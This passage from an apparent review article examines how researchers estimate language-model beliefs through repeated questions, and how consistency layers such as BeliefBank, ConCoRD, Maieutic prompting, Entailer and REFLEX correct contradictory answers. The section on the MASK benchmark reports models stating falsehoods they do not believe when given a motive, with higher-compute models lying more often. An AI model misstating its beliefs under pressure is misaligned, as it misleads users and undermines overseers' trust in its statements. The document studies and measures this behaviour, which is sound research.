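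Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Different reasoning still usually led to beliefs similar enough that one was informative about the other. This experiment covered only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of which was among the strongest models in the main test.

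Questions asked in fresh conversations measure what the model tends to believe before it has considered a case at length, but in a given conversation the model may have reasoned its way to a different probability and acted on that. To explain a decision made in that conversation, a researcher should ask about the belief in the same conversation, after the model has done that reasoning.

### Do decisions agree with the stated probability?

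Yamin and colleagues compared stated probabilities with decisions about the same patients. They used four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in children) and sampled 200 cases from each, with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The tests require no assumptions about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

A statistical test showed that, in all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probability did not. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of the effect by predicting the diagnosis first from the probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 4.9% for GPT-5 with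 high reasoning. The intervals for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero.

Yamin and colleagues say that an agent that fails this test knows more than it says. But an agent could also fail because of random variation. If the stated probability is a noisy reading of a belief, and the decision depends on the same belief, the decision adds information just because it is a second reading. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient would show how much of the gap is noise.

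An agent that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added a requirement that decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, six were compatible with no consistent increase, and the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on those cases, from a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. Passing shows only that the tests have not ruled out that the model holds the belief, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

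They also tested a version of the prompt with a notice before the question, which told the model that its probabilities would be scored by squared error. Squared error rewards an honest probability, so the notice gives the model no reason to change its answer. The root-mean-square difference between answers with and without the notice averaged 0.123, and repeated answers to the standard prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.097.

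These two figures are not directly comparable, although they seem to show that the notice had an effect. Two independent answers to the same prompt, each with standard deviation s, have a root-mean-square difference of s√2, because both vary. Using the unrounded average for s gives 0.136, which is more than the observed 0.123. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Difference expected from noise alone | Difference with the notice |
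|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.218 |

Only Llama 4 Scout clearly changed its answers by more than chance would explain. Subtracting the noise leaves √(0.218² − 0.136²), or about 0.17, a large shift for a probability. The shift was clearest on diabetes, where repeated answers had a standard deviation of only 0.04 but the notice changed them by 0.25. On heart disease, noise could explain nearly all of the difference.

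The other three models differ by less than noise alone would normally produce in independent answers. The paired answers may not have been independent, or the two statistics may have averaged the variation differently. The figures can support a real shift in Llama 4 Scout and no obvious shift in the others, but nothing more precise. They also provide little evidence about paraphrase, because the clinical question was worded identically in both versions.

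### Consistency as a sign of credibility

Using several prompts can also be useful without estimating a belief. If a model's answer changes when irrelevant context changes, the answer may be wrong. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned this idea into a score called cross-contextual consistency. They keep the question the same and add a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they note that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then ask, "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?"

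Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, and compared the two distributions. The score is 1 minus a distance between the distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They compared it with three other measures of confidence: agreement among answers to the identical question (resampling), agreement among answers to paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over 16 models.

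| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-report | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual answers) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
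| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain resampling on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to paraphrases written by a language model, which can change a question's meaning, as happened with the question about the two Niles. Anyone using rewording to measure confidence should therefore first check that the paraphrases preserve the meaning.

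Adding sentences worked best on average, but its lead over resampling was small on several benchmarks and did not hold for every model. On the statistics questions, resampling was better for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.60 against 0.55. The two methods also compare answers differently, so the added sentences may not explain the whole lead. When Wu and colleagues replaced their distance with a simpler one, most of the signal remained, but that version still compared answers with and without added sentences.

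Under this definition, a model that answers yes half the time, with or without the extra sentence, should get a perfect score even though it is guessing, because its two answer distributions are identical. Resampling would reveal the guessing. The two methods detect different kinds of instability, so it would make sense to use both.

It is also hard to be sure that an added sentence is neutral. Wu and colleagues found that the sentences didn't systematically raise or lower the number of right answers to the statistics questions in any of 26 models. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that every sentence is neutral, and sentences that help could cancel out sentences that mislead.

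A wrong answer can also be stable. Wu and colleagues found a sizeable group of statistics questions on which the models' answers were mostly wrong but changed little when the context changed, perhaps because the models had learned the same misconceptions. For these questions, a high score reflects how firmly a model holds an answer, so it shouldn't be used as a sign that the answer is true.

### Checking a belief before calling a statement a lie

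Tests of lying also use several questions to establish a belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 examples and tested 30 models. Each example has a proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", and a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it. The evaluators also ask the model about the proposition three times without giving it that motive. For yes/no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model reads each reply and records which version of the proposition the reply supports. A program then checks whether the statement the model made when it had the motive contradicts its belief.

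If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or the model doesn't know, the evaluators record "no belief", and nothing the model says under pressure counts as a lie. But the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies among all examples, including those with no belief, so inconsistency can raise it. Suppose two models each lie in 40% of the examples where they have a belief. A model with a belief in every example scores 60%, while one with a belief in only 70% of them lies in 28% of all examples and scores 72%.

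Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more opportunities to be caught lying. This may partly explain why models trained with more computation had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60), but it is unlikely to explain every difference between models. To analyze why some models lie more than others, Ren and colleagues also computed the rate of lying without the no-belief examples. That rate is fairer for comparing models of different sizes.

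The three neutral questions repeat one prompt, so they are mostly a test for random variation, and a fairly weak one. A model that answers yes 80% of the time will give three matching answers in 52% of attempts (0.8³ + 0.2³), and one that answers at random will do so in 25%. The indirect questions come closer to testing the effect of rewording, but they apply only to yes/no propositions. A numerical answer that depends on how the neutral question is phrased could pass all the checks.

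One category of examples, in which the model's private instructions supply the relevant facts, includes no belief questions, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also used the benchmark. The evaluators assume that the model accepts what it has been told. This seems reasonable for most facts but would not hold if the model had strong reasons to doubt them.

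The labels have some independent support. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been a lie. Its answers matched the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. These checks suggest that the benchmark mostly detects what it is meant to detect, although GPT-4o's later answers are also just responses to a prompt.

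### What the questions have in common

Asking more questions reduces the error in an estimate of a belief only to the extent that the errors in the answers are independent. Suppose the error in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 answers has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10/√16, or 0.025. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.3, that figure is 0.059, and adding more similar questions can't bring it below 0.055. Averaging doesn't remove the error that all the questions share, and to a researcher that error looks like part of the belief.

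Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts are similar to one another. They come from seven templates, and most of the decisions differ only in a number, such as a threshold of 10% instead of 20%. The case descriptions vary much less than the tasks, since within each domain every prompt about a case presents the facts in the same words. If a model gave too much weight to a patient's age because of how the profile listed it, all 16 answers would reflect the mistake, and so would the fitted belief.

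Their results are strong evidence that a capable model's probabilities, decisions and bets about one description agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that its belief would stay the same if the patient were described differently. To test that, a researcher could write each profile in several ways, ask all 16 questions about each version, and check whether the fitted belief changes more between versions than between repetitions of the same version. None of the nine models was a Claude or Gemini model, so it is uncertain how far the findings extend to other leading systems.

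The method also deals only with unknowns that have two possible values. A single number between 0 and 1 cannot represent a belief about the length of the Danube, which would need a probability for every plausible length. And because the method estimates the belief about each case separately, it can miss contradictions between beliefs. If a model firmly held the three contradictory beliefs about swallows, birds and gills in every framing, a separate number for each statement would predict its answers almost perfectly without revealing the contradiction.

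## How does a consistency layer correct a model's answers?

A consistency layer automatically compares a model's answers to different questions, which is the only way to find contradictions like the one about swallows. Choosing which answers to change is the hard part, because a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one.

### Finding the cheapest change

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" with a confidence of 0.9 and yes to "Is a swallow a fish?" with 0.6. The layer has one rule, that nothing is both a bird and a fish, and breaking it carries a penalty of 1.0. Changing an answer carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it.

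| Bird | Fish | Cost of overturned answers | Cost of broken rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| yes | no | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| no | no | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The second row is the cheapest, so the layer keeps "bird" and changes "fish" to no.

This is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. The input is a list of weighted conditions, and the task is to choose true or false for every statement so that the unsatisfied conditions have the smallest total weight. The conditions include both the model's answers and the rules, so the program that solves the problem, called a solver, can change an answer or violate a rule. If the penalty in the example were 0.5, leaving the contradiction in place would give the smallest total weight.

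Adding more statements can change which answer the layer overturns. In an example from the *BeliefBank* paper, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.7 in "plant", 0.9 in "tree" and 0.8 in "vertebrate" (these numbers are invented). Dropping an answer carries a penalty equal to its confidence, and suppose there is a penalty of 1.0 for breaking either of two rules, that trees are plants and that no plant is a vertebrate. If the layer considered only "plant" and "vertebrate", it would drop "plant", which has the lower confidence. But with "tree" included, dropping "plant" also breaks the rule that trees are plants, for a total penalty of 1.7. Dropping both "plant" and "tree" gives 1.6, while dropping only "vertebrate" gives 0.8. The layer therefore drops "vertebrate" and keeps "plant", because the model also answered that a pine is a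 tree.

### The violation rate

To measure how far a set of answers breaks the rules, Kassner and colleagues use the violation rate:

τ = (rules whose condition the model accepts but whose conclusion it doesn't) / (rules whose condition the model accepts)

Consistency is 1 − τ. Suppose a model accepts that a swallow is a bird, is a fish, has wings and has gills, but denies that it is a mammal. The table shows how five rules apply to these answers before and after the layer changes the "fish" answer from yes to no.

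| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If X is a bird, X has wings | satisfied | satisfied |
| If X is a bird, X is not a fish | broken | satisfied |
| If X is a fish, X is not a bird | broken | does not apply |
| If X is a fish, X has gills | satisfied | does not apply |
| If X is a mammal, X has fur | does not apply | does not apply |

Before the change, four rules apply and the answers break two of them, so τ is 2/4 and consistency is 50%. After the change, two rules apply and the answers break neither, so consistency is 100%. The stored answers still include the claim that a swallow has gills, but this doesn't lower the score, because the measure covers only the listed rules and none of them connects birds with gills.

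### BeliefBank

BeliefBank, the system that Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, adds a store of answers and a solver to a question-answering model without changing the model itself. They used Macaw Large, which is small by current standards. It chose between "yes" and "no" and reported a confidence.

They took most of their rules from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and filtered them by hand. For example, an entry that dogs have tails became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". For the exclusions, they assumed that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy, such as birds and fish, never overlap, and wrote two rules for each pair of categories. This produced 2,612 rules in total, with 1,836 implications and 776 exclusions.

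An implication is satisfied whenever its condition is false. If a model accepts that a poodle is a dog but denies that it has a tail, the solver can therefore satisfy the rule that dogs have tails by deciding that the poodle isn't a dog. Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", so that denying the category also incurs a penalty. They set the rule weights by trying different values on 1,072 facts about seven entities that they kept out of the main test.

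The main test presented 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants in ten batches. After each batch, the solver processed all the answers collected so far. Each animal or plant had about 147 statements, which allows far too many combinations of true and false to check one by one, but solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

BeliefBank can also use feedback, which places three stored answers before a new question. Kassner and colleagues tried choosing these at random from the answers about the same entity, and also choosing the ones most likely to clash with a yes or a no to the new question. For "Is a poodle an animal?", the second method might pick "A poodle is a dog" and "A poodle is a mammal", since a no would contradict both. Unlike the solver, which changes answers after they are stored, feedback changes the model's answer through its prompt.

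The table shows the results after the last batch. The F1 score combines recall (the share of true statements that the system accepts) with precision (the share of accepted statements that are true). Kassner and colleagues preferred it to plain accuracy because most of the statements are false, so a system that denied everything would get most of them right.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
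| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random answers about the entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver accounts for most of the improvement, and adding feedback to it raises F1 by less than one point. On its own, random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points but left consistency unchanged, so a model's answers can become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Kassner and colleagues speculated that feedback might direct the model to relevant facts or settle an ambiguity, as "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird. Feeding back random answers about other entities made no significant difference.

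How well feedback works also depends on the quality of the stored answers. When Kassner and colleagues collected all the raw answers first and then asked every question again with relevant ones as context, F1 was 74.5. F1 was higher when they worked in batches and used the improved answers from each batch as context for the next.

### Why overturning answers can make them more accurate

Nothing in the solver tells it which statements are true, so the gain in accuracy needs an explanation. It lies mainly in the kind of mistakes the model made. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. These figures give an F1 of

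2 × 0.98 × 0.54 / (0.98 + 0.54) = 0.70

which is close to the reported score. For every 100 true statements, the model accepted 98, along with about 83 false ones, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". Most of its errors were therefore mistaken yes answers, which exclusion rules are good at exposing.

When a true answer and a false one conflict, the true one usually has more support from the model's other answers. True statements about a pine tend to imply each other, while an isolated false claim that it is a vertebrate conflicts with many of them and follows from few. If recall had stayed at 98%, the solver's F1 of 85.8 would mean a precision of about 76%, or about 30 false statements accepted instead of 83. The solver can go wrong when mistaken answers support each other, and it did overturn some correct answers.

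Making answers consistent is not enough to make them accurate. After the first batch, the solver had already raised consistency to 98.2%, but F1 was only 72.3, compared with 69.2 for the raw answers. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell slightly while F1 rose by more than 13 points. Early on, with only a few stored answers, the solver could remove contradictions but had little evidence about which side of each was right.

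The way Kassner and colleagues produced the correct answers probably makes the solver look more accurate than it is. They labelled by hand only the statements that did not follow from any others, then used the rules to derive the remaining labels. If a rule was wrong about some entity, as "birds can fly" is wrong about penguins, the derived label could be wrong too, and the solver would be marked correct for applying the same faulty rule. Kassner and colleagues call these labels "silver" for this reason. The measured benefit of random feedback doesn't have this problem, since that method uses no rules.

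### ConCoRD

BeliefBank works only where someone has already written suitable rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the hand-made rules with estimates from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, ConCoRD, also handles questions with answers other than yes and no. It has four steps:

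1. The original model proposes one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A second model turns each question and candidate into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
3. The NLI model compares the statements in pairs and gives each relation it finds a probability. ConCoRD discards relations with a probability below a chosen threshold.
4. A MaxSAT solver selects the best combination of answers.

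The selection uses a factor graph, which scores a combination of answers by multiplying many smaller scores, called factors. A unary factor depends on one answer. If the model gives a candidate probability p, accepting it contributes p/(1 − p) and rejecting it contributes 1. A pairwise factor depends on two answers. It is 1 if they respect the relation between them and 1 − q if they break it, where q is the NLI model's probability for that relation. The total score is

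score = ∏ (p/(1 − p))^β × ∏ (1 − q)^(1 − β)

with the first product running over the accepted answers and the second over the broken relations. The parameter β sets the balance between the two models. At β = 1, ConCoRD returns the original answers, and at β = 0 it considers only the relations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of penalties, which makes this a weighted MaxSAT problem like the one about swallows.

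Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a model whose most probable answer is Tbilisi both for the capital of Afghanistan and for the capital of Georgia. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.8 and Batumi 0.2 for Georgia. The NLI model gives a probability of 0.9 that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both. With these invented numbers and β = 0.5, the scores are:

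| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 0.70 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 1.81 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 0.55 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.45 |

ConCoRD therefore changes the first answer to Kabul. If β were above about 0.85, it would leave both answers as Tbilisi.

Mitchell and colleagues used validation questions to choose β separately for each model and task. For Macaw-Large on the BeliefBank data, the best value was 0.753. At that setting, overturning an answer with a probability of 0.9 carries a penalty of 0.753 × ln 9, or 1.65, while ignoring a contradiction with a probability of 0.9 carries a penalty of 0.247 × ln 10, or 0.57. It would take three such contradictions to overturn the answer. The best values for questions about images were lower, at 0.208 and 0.395, so the relations had more influence.

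Like BeliefBank, ConCoRD can satisfy an implication by rejecting the statement that implies the other. If a statement implies many others and the model answers that a few of them are false, the solver may get the best score by rejecting the original statement, even if those few answers were the mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues addressed this by scoring combinations that accept both sides of an implication higher than those that satisfy it by rejecting one. This raised F1 from 0.886 to 0.931 for a three-billion-parameter version of Macaw, but made only a small difference for Macaw-Large.

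### What ConCoRD achieved

Mitchell and colleagues compared the raw answers with two corrected versions, one using the relations from the NLI model and the other using BeliefBank's hand-made rules. They again measured consistency as 1 − τ, against the hand-made rules.

| | Macaw-Large, F1 | Macaw-Large, consistency | Macaw-3B, F1 | Macaw-3B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
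| ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| Hand-made rules | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.936 |

The estimated relations gave a higher F1 than the hand-made rules for both models, which surprised Mitchell and colleagues. They suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list. An NLI model can also detect relations that the hand-made rules omit.

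This result eases the worry about BeliefBank's labels. If agreement between the rules and the labels had produced most of the gain, the hand-made rules should have come first here, but they came second. Still, the raw F1 for Macaw-Large is far above the 69.3 that Kassner and colleagues reported, so the sizes of the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

Macaw-Large scored higher using only contradictions (F1 of 0.892) than using only implications (0.827, slightly below its raw score). Macaw-3B scored higher using only implications (0.917) than using only contradictions (0.865). The explanation based on mistaken yes answers and exclusion rules therefore fits Macaw-Large, the smaller model, better.

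Mitchell and colleagues also tested ConCoRD on two models that answer questions about images, LXMERT and ViLT. Each image came with several related questions, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?", and ConCoRD chose between the model's two most probable answers to each. Accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.706 for LXMERT and from 0.784 to 0.804 for ViLT. The share of images for which every answer was right rose by 4.9 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively.

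ConCoRD could only choose between the two answers that the model proposed. If it had picked the right answer whenever one of the two was right, accuracy would have been 0.824 for LXMERT and 0.882 for ViLT. ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible improvement for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT.

ConCoRD can also use facts from outside the model. Given a sentence stating that Melbourne was Australia's first capital, it treated the sentence as true and changed the model's answer from Canberra to Melbourne. On questions people had typed into Google, this raised the overlap with the right answer by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the longer, more complicated sentences were harder for the NLI model.

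### Later systems

Both papers tested small models that made obvious mistakes. A current model is unlikely to accept that a poodle is a bathroom, so a solver would probably have less to correct. Several newer systems use parts of the same design on larger models, but they mostly check reasoning from supplied text rather than a model's beliefs about the world.

The method closest to BeliefBank is in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give a model a set of premises, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and ask it around five related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as implied by the premises, contradicted by them or left undecided. The model then translates its answer into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is compatible with the premises and the earlier answers.

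If the answers conflict, the solver identifies a group that cannot all be true, and the model revises one or more of them. The solver then checks the revision. After two failed attempts, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown". The solver here does not weigh confidences or choose the correction.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025. A set counts as consistent if all its answers are compatible with each other and with the premises.

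| Method | Accuracy | Share of consistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Written reasoning before each answer | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Solver check, with clashing answers changed to "unknown" | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Solver check and repair by the model | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Majority voting made individual answers slightly more accurate than checking and repairing did, but more than a third of the sets remained inconsistent. Sampling the same question repeatedly can't reveal whether its answer conflicts with the answer to a different question. The other four models in this comparison, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same pattern.

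The exact figures need some caution. Another table in the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 a starting accuracy of 0.68 and a starting consistency of 0.62. In that table, the solver check alone raises consistency to 0.92, while the share of "unknown" answers rises only from 18% to 19%. Repairing 30% of the sets by changing at least one of about five answers to "unknown" should have raised that share by roughly six percentage points. The discrepancy matters because Salla and colleagues cite the stable share as evidence that the system doesn't become consistent by declining to answer.

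*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Its system corrects collections of about 30 claims from different documents. The system uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims is consistent, so it can look for conflicts that comparing two claims at a time would miss. When a group is inconsistent, the system repeatedly splits it to find a minimal set of conflicting claims, then deletes as few claims as it can to resolve the conflicts.

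When asked in a single request to pick out the largest consistent set of claims drawn from Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the claims that should have stayed. The step-by-step method kept 96.8%. But on a second dataset, the single request worked better for this model, keeping 98.4% against 95.8%, so a strong model can sometimes do without the step-by-step method. Deleting claims is also easier than BeliefBank's task, because the system doesn't have to decide that the opposite of a deleted claim is true.

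Other recent systems reuse individual components of earlier ones. *FactReasoner* (2025) builds a factor graph much like ConCoRD's, but uses it to compare the claims in a long answer with outside sources. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a small prototype that, like BeliefBank, stores beliefs outside an unchanged model. The prototype checks this store for an answer before querying the model, and logs every revision.

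The source of the rules still limits what such systems can correct. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by using only the relation between a statement and its negation, which holds on any subject. Both models tested did better on a logic benchmark with this method, partly because it recovered answers where they had said "unknown". *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026), which extracts facts from documents, covers more relations but needs a list of rules, such as "if X is married to Y, Y is married to X". It sends violations back to the model for up to three rounds of revision, and a program then applies the rules to any that remain.

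## What changes when the model writes the rules itself?

BeliefBank depended on thousands of rules people had filtered by hand, and ConCoRD compared only answers the model had already generated. If the layer gets its rules from the model, it can work on any question and bring in statements nobody thought to ask about. But then the rules come from the same source as the answers. The model can write a false rule, omit an important one, or write a different rule when the prompt changes.

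### Maieutic prompting

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). They had read 100 of its explained answers and found three common faults. Some explanations did not support the answer, the model sometimes gave a statement and its negation the same verdict, and it sometimes rejected an explanation it had just written. Their method tries to infer a correct answer from these unreliable explanations.

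The program starts with a statement and prompts the model to explain why it is true and why it is false. For example, GPT-3 completed "War cannot have a tie? True, because" by writing that a war always has a victor and a loser. The program then repeats the prompt with "False, because". Prompting for both sides can produce reasons that the model would not have generated if it had produced an answer first.

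Next, the program asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. The explanation counts as stable if the two answers are opposites. GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero", so either statement would fail. When an explanation fails, the program asks the model for reasons for and against it, which adds another level to the tree. After the second level, it removes every branch that doesn't end in a stable statement. With three explanations per side at the first level and one per side at the second, a tree has at most 18 explanations.

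An explanation that the model accepts gets the weight

w = (p − p′)/(p + p′)

where p is the probability of "true" when the model is asked about the explanation and p′ is the probability of "true" for its negation. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.3, the weight is 0.5. The tree also supplies rules, since a reason for "true" should imply the statement above it and a reason for "false" should imply the opposite. In the version that worked best, however, a separate NLI model supplied the rules by comparing all the statements in pairs, and each rule had a weight of 1. A MaxSAT solver then chose truth values for the whole tree, including the original statement.

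The table shows accuracy on three sets of true/false questions about common sense and general facts. Majority voting samples 20 explanations and takes the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Majority vote | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

These gains are large, but nearly half of the gain on Com2Sense depended on the NLI model. When Jung and colleagues instead used rules weighted by GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. The second level of the tree mattered even more. With only one level, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as majority voting. Changing or reordering the six solved examples in the prompt had less effect, and accuracy varied slightly less than it did for majority voting.

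Factually correct explanations did not guarantee a right answer. Six specialists read the explanations that the solver had accepted for 50 wrongly answered questions and found that, for 42% of the questions, all the explanations were factually correct. Many of the questions had no clear-cut answer.

The method also checks whether the model considers an explanation true, but never whether the model agrees that the explanation implies the statement above it. As Kassner and colleagues point out, the solver may therefore enforce rules that the model wrote but would reject if asked.

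### Entailer

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) added that check. The system is an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, trained to write premises that together imply a statement, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a set of premises implies a statement. The two scoring tasks are self-queries, in which the model judges what it has generated.

Entailer, for instance, gave an uncertain score to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high scores to the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Together, these premises form a proof of the claim. To score a proof, Entailer multiplies the scores of the premises by the score of the step from premises to conclusion. With invented scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for the premises and 0.97 for the step, the proof scores 0.90. If the model had given the conclusion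 only 0.60 when asked directly, Entailer would keep the proof because its score is higher. It then tries to prove the premises in the same way and stops when further proofs no longer raise the score.

Nobody had to write rules for a new question, but Entailer learned which rules to accept from human judgements. Tafjord and colleagues trained it on EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions with worked-out explanations. These explanations were all valid, so the researchers also had an early version of Entailer generate proofs of wrong answers. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers then judged the premises and the reasoning, labelling 7,013 premises and 3,391 reasoning steps.

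Choosing the answer with the best proof was about as accurate as asking the model directly. Both methods scored 75.2% on OBQA, a set of science questions. On QuaRTz, which asks about relationships between quantities, choosing by proof scored 75.4% and asking directly scored 74.1%. The benefit was better explanations. For correctly answered questions, readers judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of cases, compared with 34% for explanations by Macaw, the model used in BeliefBank.

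On 51 OBQA questions, Entailer's proof led to a wrong answer, while asking the model directly gave the right one. Tafjord and colleagues traced 33% of these errors to false premises, 47% to bad reasoning and 20% to flawed questions. The most common reasoning fault was a premise that restated the conclusion. They also concede that Entailer may confirm two statements that contradict each other and does not resolve the contradiction.

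### REFLEX, step by step

REFLEX, the system that Kassner and colleagues describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, adds a solver to Entailer to deal with such conflicts. It builds a belief graph, a network of statements that the model has judged and the rules that connect them. One of their examples is the question "Which animal gives live birth?", with the options "giraffe" and "spider". REFLEX handles it as follows:

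1. It turns the options into the statements "Giraffes give live birth" and "Spiders give live birth".
2. Entailer writes premises for each. Giraffes give live birth because mammals do and a giraffe is a mammal. Spiders give live birth because rodents do and a spider is a rodent.
3. Entailer scores every statement and every rule through self-queries.
4. REFLEX adds the negation of each statement and a rule that exactly one of the two is true. It also requires at least one option to be right and sets a penalty for accepting more than one.
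5. It repeats the process for the premises and the negations, down to a fixed depth. A graph has over 350 nodes on average.
6. A MaxSAT solver finds the truth values with the lowest total cost.
7. REFLEX drops any rule that still conflicts with those values. The remaining graph has no contradictions and serves as the explanation of the answer.

The model accepted both statements. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 for giraffes, 0.9 for spiders and 0.55 for "Spiders do not give live birth", which it also accepts. Suppose also that breaking any rule carries a penalty of 1.0, and that the model is certain that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The table uses these invented numbers to show four of the possible outcomes for this small part of the graph.

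| Change | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total cost | exp(−cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Reject "Spiders give live birth" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Reject "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| Reject "Giraffes give live birth" | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.06 |

The second row has the lowest penalty, so the answer is "giraffe". The extra statements change the outcome, as they did with the pine in BeliefBank. With only the two original answers, the layer would reject "giraffe".

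The last column shows the weight that Kassner and colleagues give each combination. Dividing a weight by the sum of the weights of all combinations gives a probability. The combination with the lowest cost therefore has the highest weight. They describe the goal as finding the "minimum overall weight", but this is a slip, since they go on to minimise the cost.

REFLEX rescales the model's confidence so that a model-written rule has almost no influence unless the model is nearly certain of it. A confidence c in a statement becomes exp(9(c − 1)), so 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.41. For model-written rules, the formula is 1.02 × exp(36(c − 1)), so 0.99 becomes 0.71 and 0.90 becomes 0.03.

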